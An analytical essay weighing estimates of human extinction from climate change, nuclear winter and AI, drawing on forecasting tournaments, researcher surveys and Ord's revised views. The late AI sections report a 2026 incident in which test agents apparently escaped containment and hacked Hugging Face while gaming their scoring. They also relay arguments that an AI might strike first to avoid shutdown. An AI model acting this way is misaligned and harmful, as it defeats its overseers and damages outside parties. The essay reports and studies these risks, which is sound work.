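Past climates also suggest that a runaway is hard to start. Halstead notes that global temperatures have been more than 17°C higher several times without a runaway that killed all life. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Sun was slightly dimmer then, but it counts strongly against Leslie's fear. Methane from thawing ground would raise f, but it breaks down in the air within about a decade, so a slow release would not build up for centuries.

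That the planet stayed habitable doesn't mean that every species did well. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Climate Endgame* that climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions, and that people are now adding carbon at a speed with no geological precedent. Halstead replies that hot periods and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster since the start of the Cretaceous period, 145 million years ago, and he discusses a theory that earlier life and geography were unusually vulnerable. The most recent of the five extinctions falls within that span, at the end of the Cretaceous, but it doesn't refute him because a huge asteroid hit at that time. But the record he cites is better evidence about high temperatures than about the present speed of change.

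Clouds might cause a sudden jump in temperature without a full runaway. In some models, the low cloud decks that shade much of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 ppm, adding 8°C of warming over years to decades. Kemp and colleagues warn that the concentration could approach this level by the end of the century. Halstead finds it hard to construct a plausible scenario in which it does. If the land and sea went on absorbing about half of all emissions, it would take roughly 3.3 trillion tonnes of carbon to reach 1,200 ppm, slightly more than his upper estimate of what people could extract. But Kemp and colleagues suggest that the land and sea may already be absorbing a smaller share. They also mention a more drastic cloud feedback, but the simulation they cite models a planet entirely covered by ocean.

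Halstead thinks the cloud jump could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people and leave billions of survivors in an extreme greenhouse climate lasting millennia.

### What people did and what scientists learned

In the years around Ord's book, researchers lowered their estimates of extreme warming because they had come to expect lower emissions and had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. Ord treats lower emissions as a change that people caused and the narrower range as a discovery that the risk had always been smaller than it seemed.

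Many of the direst climate predictions assume RCP8.5, the highest of the standard paths forecasters use to describe future emissions. Ord said in 2024 that the world was clearly not on that path and was heading somewhere between the lowest two of the original four. In 2022 Halstead estimated that existing policies would most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming, whereas researchers had once expected 4°C. He put the chance of 4°C at about 5%, and thought the chance of 6°C had fallen from more than 10% to well below 1%.

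Kemp and colleagues are more cautious. They cite a range of 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100 on the trajectory at that time, and a finding that RCP8.5 had matched total emissions up to then better than any other pathway. They accept that this match may not continue as renewable energy gets cheaper, but add that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5 35% more likely. A 35% increase matters little if the starting probability is small, since it would raise a probability of 1% to only 1.35%.

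The estimated range for climate sensitivity barely changed between about 1980 and 2021. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C until its sixth assessment, in 2021, narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* calls this mixed news, since the narrower range also makes a reassuringly low sensitivity less likely. The risk of extinction depends mainly on the upper end. "Likely" means at least a two-thirds chance, so Ord read the old range as leaving about a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C.

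Kemp and colleagues say that the sixth assessment still leaves an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the assessment's ranges. If Ord's reading also applies to the new range, the chance that it is above 4°C is about 1 in 6. The IPCC puts the chance that it is above 5°C at no more than 1 in 20, so the chance that it is above 4.5°C should lie between these two figures, probably at around 9%. The 18% figure is close to what the old range implied.

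The table compares the two changes by applying the logarithmic formula to the upper end of each likely range. It shows the eventual warming from CO2 alone if the concentration stayed at its approximate 2100 level, both on the highest path and on RCP4.5, the medium-low path that Halstead considers most likely.

| Emissions path | Sensitivity of 4.5°C (old upper end) | Sensitivity of 4°C (new upper end) |
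|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5, about 940 ppm | 7.9°C | 7.0°C |
| RCP4.5, about 540 ppm | 4.3°C | 3.8°C |

Lower emissions account for most of the fall in this high-end warming. Moving to the lower path removes more than 3°C, while narrowing the sensitivity range removes less than 1°C. But Ord's division slightly overstates what people achieved, because part of the move away from RCP8.5 came from better knowledge. He says the original paths were somewhat arbitrary, and Halstead thinks some researchers had overestimated how much coal anyone could burn. Nobody knows what emissions would have been without climate policy and cheap solar power, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 3°C was prevented and how much was never likely to happen.

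### The case that extreme warming is under-studied

Kemp and colleagues call the possibility that climate change could end humanity "a dangerously underexplored topic", though they don't claim it is likely. Much of their evidence is about what researchers have left out. The IPCC had published 14 special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change. Its main reports also gave warming of at least 3°C less coverage than its likelihood warranted. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine and war.

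"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, gives three reasons why research has focused on low levels of warming and simple risk analyses. International targets of 1.5°C and 2°C directed attention to low levels of warming, climate scientists tend to avoid sounding alarmist, and studies of how one failure leads to another are difficult to do.

According to Kemp and colleagues, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of maize production in the four biggest growing regions combined rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. On a medium-high path for emissions and population, about 2 billion would live in such places by 2070. Many of these places are in politically fragile states, and Kemp and colleagues worry that local failures there could spread through trade, finance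 and migration.

None of this comes close to describing how everyone would die. The 2 billion are people expected to live in places that will be dangerously hot, and some of them would move or adapt. Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Most of their evidence is relevant to that threshold, which would leave about 6 billion people alive.

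Halstead also disagrees about how much researchers know. He says there is a rich literature on warming of up to 4.4°C, and less than a 1% chance of exceeding that under likely policies. He cites models in which 4°C of warming does damage equivalent to about 5% of world economic output. In other models the figure is about 25%, though he considers their statistical assumptions questionable. In almost all of these models, people are still richer on average than today because economies keep growing.

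He accepts that even the best models omit some serious dangers. At 4°C of warming, models give a 1–5% chance of collapse for the Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe, and he thinks they probably understate it. A collapse could weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, which could be dire. He also mentions the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea levels by about 5 metres over a century.

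Halstead built several models of direct extinction from climate change and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from climate change within a century is 100 times higher, but it also includes permanent collapse, so the two aren't strictly comparable. *Extinction of the human species* notes that other critics have also called Ord's climate estimate too high.

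Kemp and Halstead published within weeks of each other in 2022, so neither was responding to the other. They disagree partly about what to do when research is missing. Kemp and colleagues treat deep uncertainty as a reason to study the worst cases first. That is sensible advice for a research funder, but a gap in the literature doesn't by itself make extinction likely. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 has the same weakness as the low estimates from the pandemic models, since his models may omit something important. If there were a 1% chance that they were badly wrong and the true risk was 1 in 1,000, that would add another 1 in 100,000, doubling his estimate but still leaving it very low.

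### Who gets charged for a multiplied risk

Most people who rank climate change higher than Halstead does are thinking of its indirect effects. Drought might contribute to a war between nuclear powers, or a hotter world might be unable to recover from a pandemic. Kemp and colleagues define an "extinction threat" as a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk. By that definition, climate change could be a major threat even if heat and hunger did not kill the last survivors.

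*Climate change problem profile* gives a guess of at most about 1 in 1,000 for climate change's contribution to other existential risks. A commenter on the profile complained that hardly any serious researcher argues that climate change has a significant chance of directly causing extinction, so a low estimate of that risk addresses a claim few people make. The commenter also thought the meaning of "directly" was debatable.

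Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is again about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He concentrates on war between major powers. Climate change might damage farming, which might cause civil war, which might draw in neighbours. He finds it hard to see how this would be an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China. Climate change is a more plausible cause of war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but he expects other causes to matter much more there too.

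Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 looks low beside the 1.7 percentage points of existential risk that Ord attributed to great-power war. If climate change were responsible for 1% of that risk, its contribution would be 0.017%, or 17 times Halstead's figure. Unless Halstead thinks such a war is less dangerous than Ord does, his figure requires great confidence that hunger and migration will hardly affect relations between states for a century.

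A larger estimate of its indirect risk would not necessarily move climate change far up the ranking. Ord's estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war are for the world people expect, which includes a warmer climate, so the table already counts any catastrophe that warming helps to cause under its final cause. Moving that risk to the climate row would mean subtracting it from another. Even attributing all 1.7 percentage points of the risk from great-power war to climate change, which nobody proposes, would raise its row only to 1.8%, below Ord's 2% for "other man-made risks" and far below his 10% for AI.

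Climate change could also raise the risk in ways other than war, so 1.8% isn't a strict ceiling. But given Ord's numbers, climate change's low rank depends little on how he classified the indirect cases. It depends mainly on whether those numbers are right, especially whether the risks from AI and engineered pandemics are so much larger than the rest.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people with blast, fire and radiation, but most people live far from any likely target. Nuclear war became a serious candidate for causing human extinction in the early 1980s, when scientists found that its smoke might affect everyone. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. It absorbs sunlight, so the air around it warms and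 the ground below cools. The first models predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer, which scientists called nuclear winter.

Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that large American and international studies later moderated the most extreme predictions but upheld the basic finding. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it. Edward Teller, a physicist at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called Sagan a propagandist. Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know.

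The number of warheads then fell from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. This should have reduced the risk, but less than proportionally. In 2007, scientists found that a war between Russia and the United States could still cool the world as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. One reason may be that a few thousand warheads are enough to burn most large cities.

Since 2022 the debate has focused on food. *Extinction of the human species* reports estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The larger estimate comes from a scenario in which 4,400 warheads put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the model, harvests of the main crops fall by around 90%, countries stop trading food, and people eat half the grain that would have gone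 to livestock. About 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people modeled have no food by the end of the second year, and the explosions kill another 360 million.

That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but about a billion people would survive, which is about 200,000 times the 2022 tournament's threshold for extinction. Some countries would be much better off than others. In the model, Australia still has enough to eat because its wheat harvest hardly suffers. The survivors might then face war, disease and the loss of most industry, but the claim that those dangers would cause extinction needs a separate argument.

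Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues, also cited in *Extinction of the human species*, predicted in 2019 that there would be less soot and less harm. The US Congress had the National Academies review the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future research, the largest with 2,000 warheads, on the assumption that countries would use about half of their weapons. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads.

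The National Academies found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the stratosphere. They know much less about how modern cities burn and how societies would respond. Each step adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the amount of soot is the product of four quantities: the fuel in a city, the share of it that burns, the soot from each tonne burned and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the final answer could be off by a factor of 16.

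Ross thinks institutional interests explain much of the disagreement. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a larger nuclear programme, have mostly doubted it. He admits that neither side has been politically neutral, and he was writing in the magazine of an association that campaigns for arms control. These interests are a good reason for both groups to test their models on the same fires, but they aren't evidence of how high the soot would rise. A UN panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, in the first such UN study since 1988.

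### More danger of war, the same extinction estimate

In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that a war between great powers within the decade seemed almost unthinkable. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made such a war much easier to imagine. Both Russia and the United States spoke of devastating retaliation and raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Some in the West called for a no-fly zone, which might have led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other. In 2024, Ord thought the danger had passed its peak and had never matched that of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but was still much worse than anyone had expected when he wrote the book.

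Arms control also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, nearly lapsed in 2021 before the incoming Biden administration extended it. It could not be extended again and ended in February 2026. Ord had expected arsenals, which had been shrinking since 1986, to start growing again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and some experts had to find other careers.

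Ord concluded that nuclear risk was up, but he didn't publish a new figure for it. The two are compatible because an extinction estimate is a product:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of nuclear war × chance that such a war is existential

Sandberg's 2014 estimate of 1 in 200 a year gives a 39% chance of nuclear war over a century. Combined with Ord's 1 in 1,000, this implies that about one nuclear war in 400 would be existential. If the yearly chance of war doubled for ten years and then returned to normal, the chance of war over the century would rise to 42%, and the existential risk would rise from 0.1% to about 0.11%. If the yearly chance stayed doubled for the whole century, the existential risk would be 0.16%. Ord rounds so coarsely that his table would still list the risk as 1 in 1,000 in both cases.

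Events since 2022 have therefore changed the likelihood of nuclear war, which matters most to people alive now but least to a ranking of extinction risks. Nuclear war would move up such a ranking only if people changed their minds about what happens afterwards. Ord gave a low estimate partly because nobody had found a scientific mechanism by which an all-out war with present arsenals would cause extinction, or a solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. Neither the famine estimates nor the National Academies' review provides such a mechanism or account.

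New evidence doesn't explain the earlier fall in the estimates either. The median in the 2008 Oxford survey was at least ten times as high as both Ord's figure and the superforecasters' median in 2022. Most of the reduction in warheads had happened before 2008, and climate models published since then have generally projected worse effects from a large war. The lower figures came from different people, who probably thought harder about whether anyone would survive. Not everyone accepts these figures. *Climate change problem profile* puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at more than ten times its 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change's indirect effects, which implies a risk above 1%.

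An arms race could still change the estimate of what happens after a war, because Ord's reasoning applied to the arsenals of 2020. The effect might be smaller than one would expect from the number of warheads, since the National Academies note that once smoke blocks most sunlight, adding more may make little difference. But larger arsenals would also let countries strike more targets, including places that would have enough food under current famine models.

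## AI estimates since 2022

Since 2022, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and many more people now say publicly that it could end humanity. Estimates of that risk have risen much less. The few people known to have reconsidered their figures have mostly kept them, and the main survey of AI researchers shows a modest rise. The period the estimates cover has changed more. Some prominent researchers now give a figure for the next ten years as high as the one Ord gave in 2020 for the next hundred.

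### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 entrants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up the biological results. Over four stages, they forecast alone, discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers. The institute rewarded entrants for predicting one another's forecasts and offered prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

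The table compares the superforecasters' medians with those of specialists in each risk. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the specialists' nuclear figure comes from a reader's comment on it.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
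| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups ranked AI first, although the specialists' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons second, while engineered pathogens had the second-highest median among the specialists. The specialists' second place is less clear, because different specialists answered each question and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on pathogens. Williams writes that every group of experts rated biological risk below nuclear risk, which doesn't fit these medians.

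The specialists and superforecasters disagreed mainly over whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, whereas for engineered pathogens they disagreed mainly over whether a catastrophe would kill the last survivors. The specialists put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The specialists' medians imply that about one such catastrophe in four would cause extinction, and the superforecasters' imply about one in six, which is close for estimates this rough.

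According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments, sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people in remote places. More worried entrants replied that an AI might use up resources that people need, or attack first to stop people switching it off, and that it would have to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand over critical systems to AI. Some thought this would look too dangerous, while others thought the gains in efficiency would be too large to refuse.

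The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so the specialists were not a cross-section of AI researchers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 3% estimate is therefore closer to the view of people who study AI risk than to the view of people who build AI.

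### Why argument changed so little

Neither group persuaded the other to change its estimates much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the entrants had been following Bayes' rule, since they had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially on questions that won't be settled for decades. In line with this, the entrants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other entrants were.

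The discussion format may have contributed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from an account by McCluskey, who complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions when a few mattered most, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement that had come to nothing.

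That suspicion should matter less than it seems to, because the superforecasters had also given estimates that partly allowed for their being wrong. In a later survey, those who replied raised their median from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, and the specialists who replied raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it remained even when both assumed the technology would arrive. For extinction by 2200 instead of 2100, the medians were 3% and 7%. Much of the remaining disagreement may therefore be about how soon after its arrival advanced AI would become lethal.

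In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the institute asked a few of the entrants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the specialists had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

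The scores don't show that the specialists are also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both had expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide. Neither group's typical member beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. The institute found no significant correlation between an entrant's accuracy and their view of any long-term risk. The benchmarks show that the people who called AI progress hype were wrong about its pace, but they don't measure whether a system that can win mathematics medals will try to kill people.

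### Probabilities from Metaculus

Another ranking from the same months uses forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) took users' predictions from October 2022 for disasters this century that would kill at least 10% or at least 95% of people. Metaculus had no figures for extinction itself, so Grilo added guesses, partly his own and partly those of the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, about how likely the survivors would be to die out. The first two columns below are sums of his figures.

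| Source of risk | Kills at least 10% | Kills at least 95% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2.84% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| Nanotechnology | 1.0% | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| Synthetic biology | 9.6% | 0.86% | 0.22% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1.6% | 0.016% | 0.011% |
| Other | 7.4% | 1.7% | 0.70% |

Metaculus users gave AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology the same chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. AI ranks first for extinction because they expected three-quarters of such AI disasters to kill at least 95% of people, compared with 4% of the nuclear disasters and 9% of the biological ones. AI's first place therefore depends on a judgement about how an AI catastrophe would end, and nobody has data on that.

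Nanotechnology has its own row here, which is rare by this date, and ranks just above synthetic biology only because of a quirk in the method. In Grilo's formula, every hazard is certain to kill at least a few people, and for some hazards even a small disaster has a slight chance of leading to extinction. This adds 0.058 percentage points to nanotechnology's estimate and nothing to synthetic biology's. Without it, nanotechnology would be at about 0.19%, below synthetic biology's 0.22%.

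A worse problem, which Grilo himself pointed out, is that the users' predictions contradicted each other. They implied a 1.77% chance of extinction from any cause but a 2.84% chance from AI alone. Evidently the users hadn't checked that their answers to different questions agreed. Grilo also reported that several experienced forecasters distrusted the site's figures on this subject.

Metaculus users raised their estimates as AI improved. According to Astral Codex Ten, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared. Their estimate for a global catastrophe of any kind rose from 30% to 38%, so AI could account for the whole increase. This is one of the sharpest rises on record, but people can join or leave the site freely, and some of the increase may have come from new users who joined because they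 were worried about AI.

### What AI researchers have answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about these risks four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It describes the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) as nearly identical to those in the first two surveys, which makes the surveys unusually useful for studying change. It did not publish the 2024 answers until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

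| Survey | Even odds that AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds that AI can do every occupation | Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last column covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so, like Ord's figure, it includes some outcomes with survivors. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but a median can exaggerate a small change because people like to answer in round numbers. For example, if 49% of respondents say 10% or more and everyone else says 5% or less, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two more people in every hundred move up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of the researchers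 in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, when AI Impacts combined three wordings, the share was 51%.

The mean is a better guide here, and it rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes the 2023 figure and reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked a similar question before the event started, gave a mean of 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are evidently more worried than AI researchers in general, so an estimate can depend far more on who is asked than on the year.

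The wording of the question affected estimates about as much as the passage of a year did. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. Other researchers were asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5%, even though the broader possibility must be at least as likely as the narrower one. Because different people answered each version, this doesn't mean that any individual gave inconsistent answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a third version, which was limited to the next hundred years.

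Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked researchers how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do everything better than people. Each time, the median researcher gave "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction, a 5% chance. Over the same years, the expected date for such machines moved 14 years earlier. Researchers gave these chances on the assumption that the machines exist, so this is what one would expect if they had learned about the pace of AI but not about its dangers.

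The surveys don't follow the same people. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less in the places it recruits from. The 2024 survey's answers were also about 21 months old when published, so they can't reflect events in 2025 and 2026.

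Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports sceptics' complaint that asking about extinction in this way encourages apocalyptic answers, and that the subject distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Other evidence gives the complaint some support. When a different study let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread was a cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

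These results are compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can think that something has a one-in-ten chance of happening eventually and still worry more about what is already happening. But they suggest that many of the researchers gave a number for extinction only because someone asked for one. The format may also have inflated their answers, as it did for the college graduates whose median fell to 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the effect would be smaller for people who had already considered the subject, but the institute hadn't tested this on experts.

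*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers', and nine-tenths of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than researchers give. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about earlier estimates, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The figure could still spread further if people ask a chatbot about the risk and repeat the answer.

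### Ord's mixed verdict

Ord reassessed his estimates in his February 2024 talk. He thought a great deal had happened in AI but saw no clear direction in its effect on existential risk. He said none of his 2020 figures had changed much, which leaves his estimate for AI at about 1 in 10.

Language models were part of the reason. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to win against any opposition. Language models are not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book no longer applied directly, although he expected people would be able to build agents out of them. Language models were also trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, so researchers no longer had to teach an AI what people value, only make it act on those values. And because the models learned from human text, Ord thought their abilities might rise quickly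 to the human level and then plateau.

Ord feared that companies competing over AI would resist regulation and make it harder for the laboratories to stop if their systems became dangerous. Training language models takes so much computing power that the formerly academic laboratories had come to depend on very large companies. In 2023, Microsoft tried to take part of Google's search business with a chatbot that threatened some of its users, and Google merged its two AI laboratories to compete.

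Governments had done better than he expected. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration.

Two of Ord's more reassuring points look weaker in 2026. Companies now use language models as agents on a large scale, so his older scenario is relevant again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), AI systems are also solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This makes it less likely that their abilities will level off near those of the best humans. Ord's point about human values still holds, but an AI that understands a rule may break it anyway.

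### The 2023 statement and the events of 2026

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ord considered it part of a remarkable change, in which existential risk from AI went from a speculative academic worry to a subject for world leaders. The statement is good evidence that more people were taking the risk seriously. But it placed AI beside the other two risks, not above them, and it gave no probability, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50%.

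The most important new evidence about AI behaviour came in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them and find a way around it, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's researchers hadn't known the attack was under way and that other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

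This incident is mainly evidence about control. As with OpenAI's racing boat in 2016, the agents pursued a score by means that nobody had intended, but this case was much more serious because they harmed a real company. It also supports Omohundro's argument that systems with harmless goals may seek resources and access that help them achieve those goals. In 2020, Ord could still write that no AI system was able to do any of the things in his takeover scenario, which included breaking into other people's computers. However, the agents didn't try to hurt anyone, and people found out and stopped them. The episode should raise the estimated chance that a capable AI will break rules to reach its goal, but it provides much less information about whether an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

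In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. These appeals show that people close to the technology are worried, but they concern the pace of development. A slowdown should lower estimates of the risk over the next ten years, but it should lower estimates of the risk once superintelligence exists only if researchers use the extra time well.

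AI researchers in general were more divided, at least in late 2024. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. By November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's events. But the results aren't a reliable measure of change, because the first question was about what would make researchers optimistic rather than what they would support.

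An intelligence explosion would affect the chance of extinction only through its speed, by leaving people less time to notice and correct mistakes. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on how fast AI might advance. The magazine Exame reported that, under some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), published a month later, describes systems that can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at changing themselves. It adds that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, they show that one improvement can lead to another, but not that each leads to more than one on average.

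Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, gave a stronger warning than the executives. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, so his warning concerns the same kind of risk as Ord's estimate and can't be compared directly with the tournament's estimates.

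### Ten per cent in ten years

Coxon's resignation prompted others to state figures for extinction itself. The table gives the best known, most of them from September 2026.

| Person | Chance of human extinction from AI | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years | None stated |
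| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Not reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Not stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

The periods and conditions attached to these estimates matter as much as the percentages, but are easily lost. A summary printed above the Los Angeles Times article changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which would leave little more than three years. Hinton qualified his answer by saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

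Hubinger's figure looks like Ord's, but it covers a tenth of the time and a narrower outcome. If Ord's 10% were spread evenly over a century, the first decade would account for about 1 percentage point. Part of the difference could come from expecting superhuman AI sooner, without having learned anything new about its danger. Ord multiplied a 50% chance that superhuman AI would arrive within the century by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Someone who kept the 20% but gave a 50% chance of arrival within ten years would reach 10% for that decade.

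The pace of AI progress can't explain the highest figures in the same way. Even someone certain that superhuman AI would arrive tomorrow would get no more than 20% from Ord's reasoning, and less for extinction alone. Irving and Marcus Williams must therefore think that advanced AI is much more dangerous than Ord did, at least under the conditions they had in mind. They might have learned this from systems the public hasn't seen, or they might always have thought so. Nobody can tell which without earlier figures from the same people for the same question.

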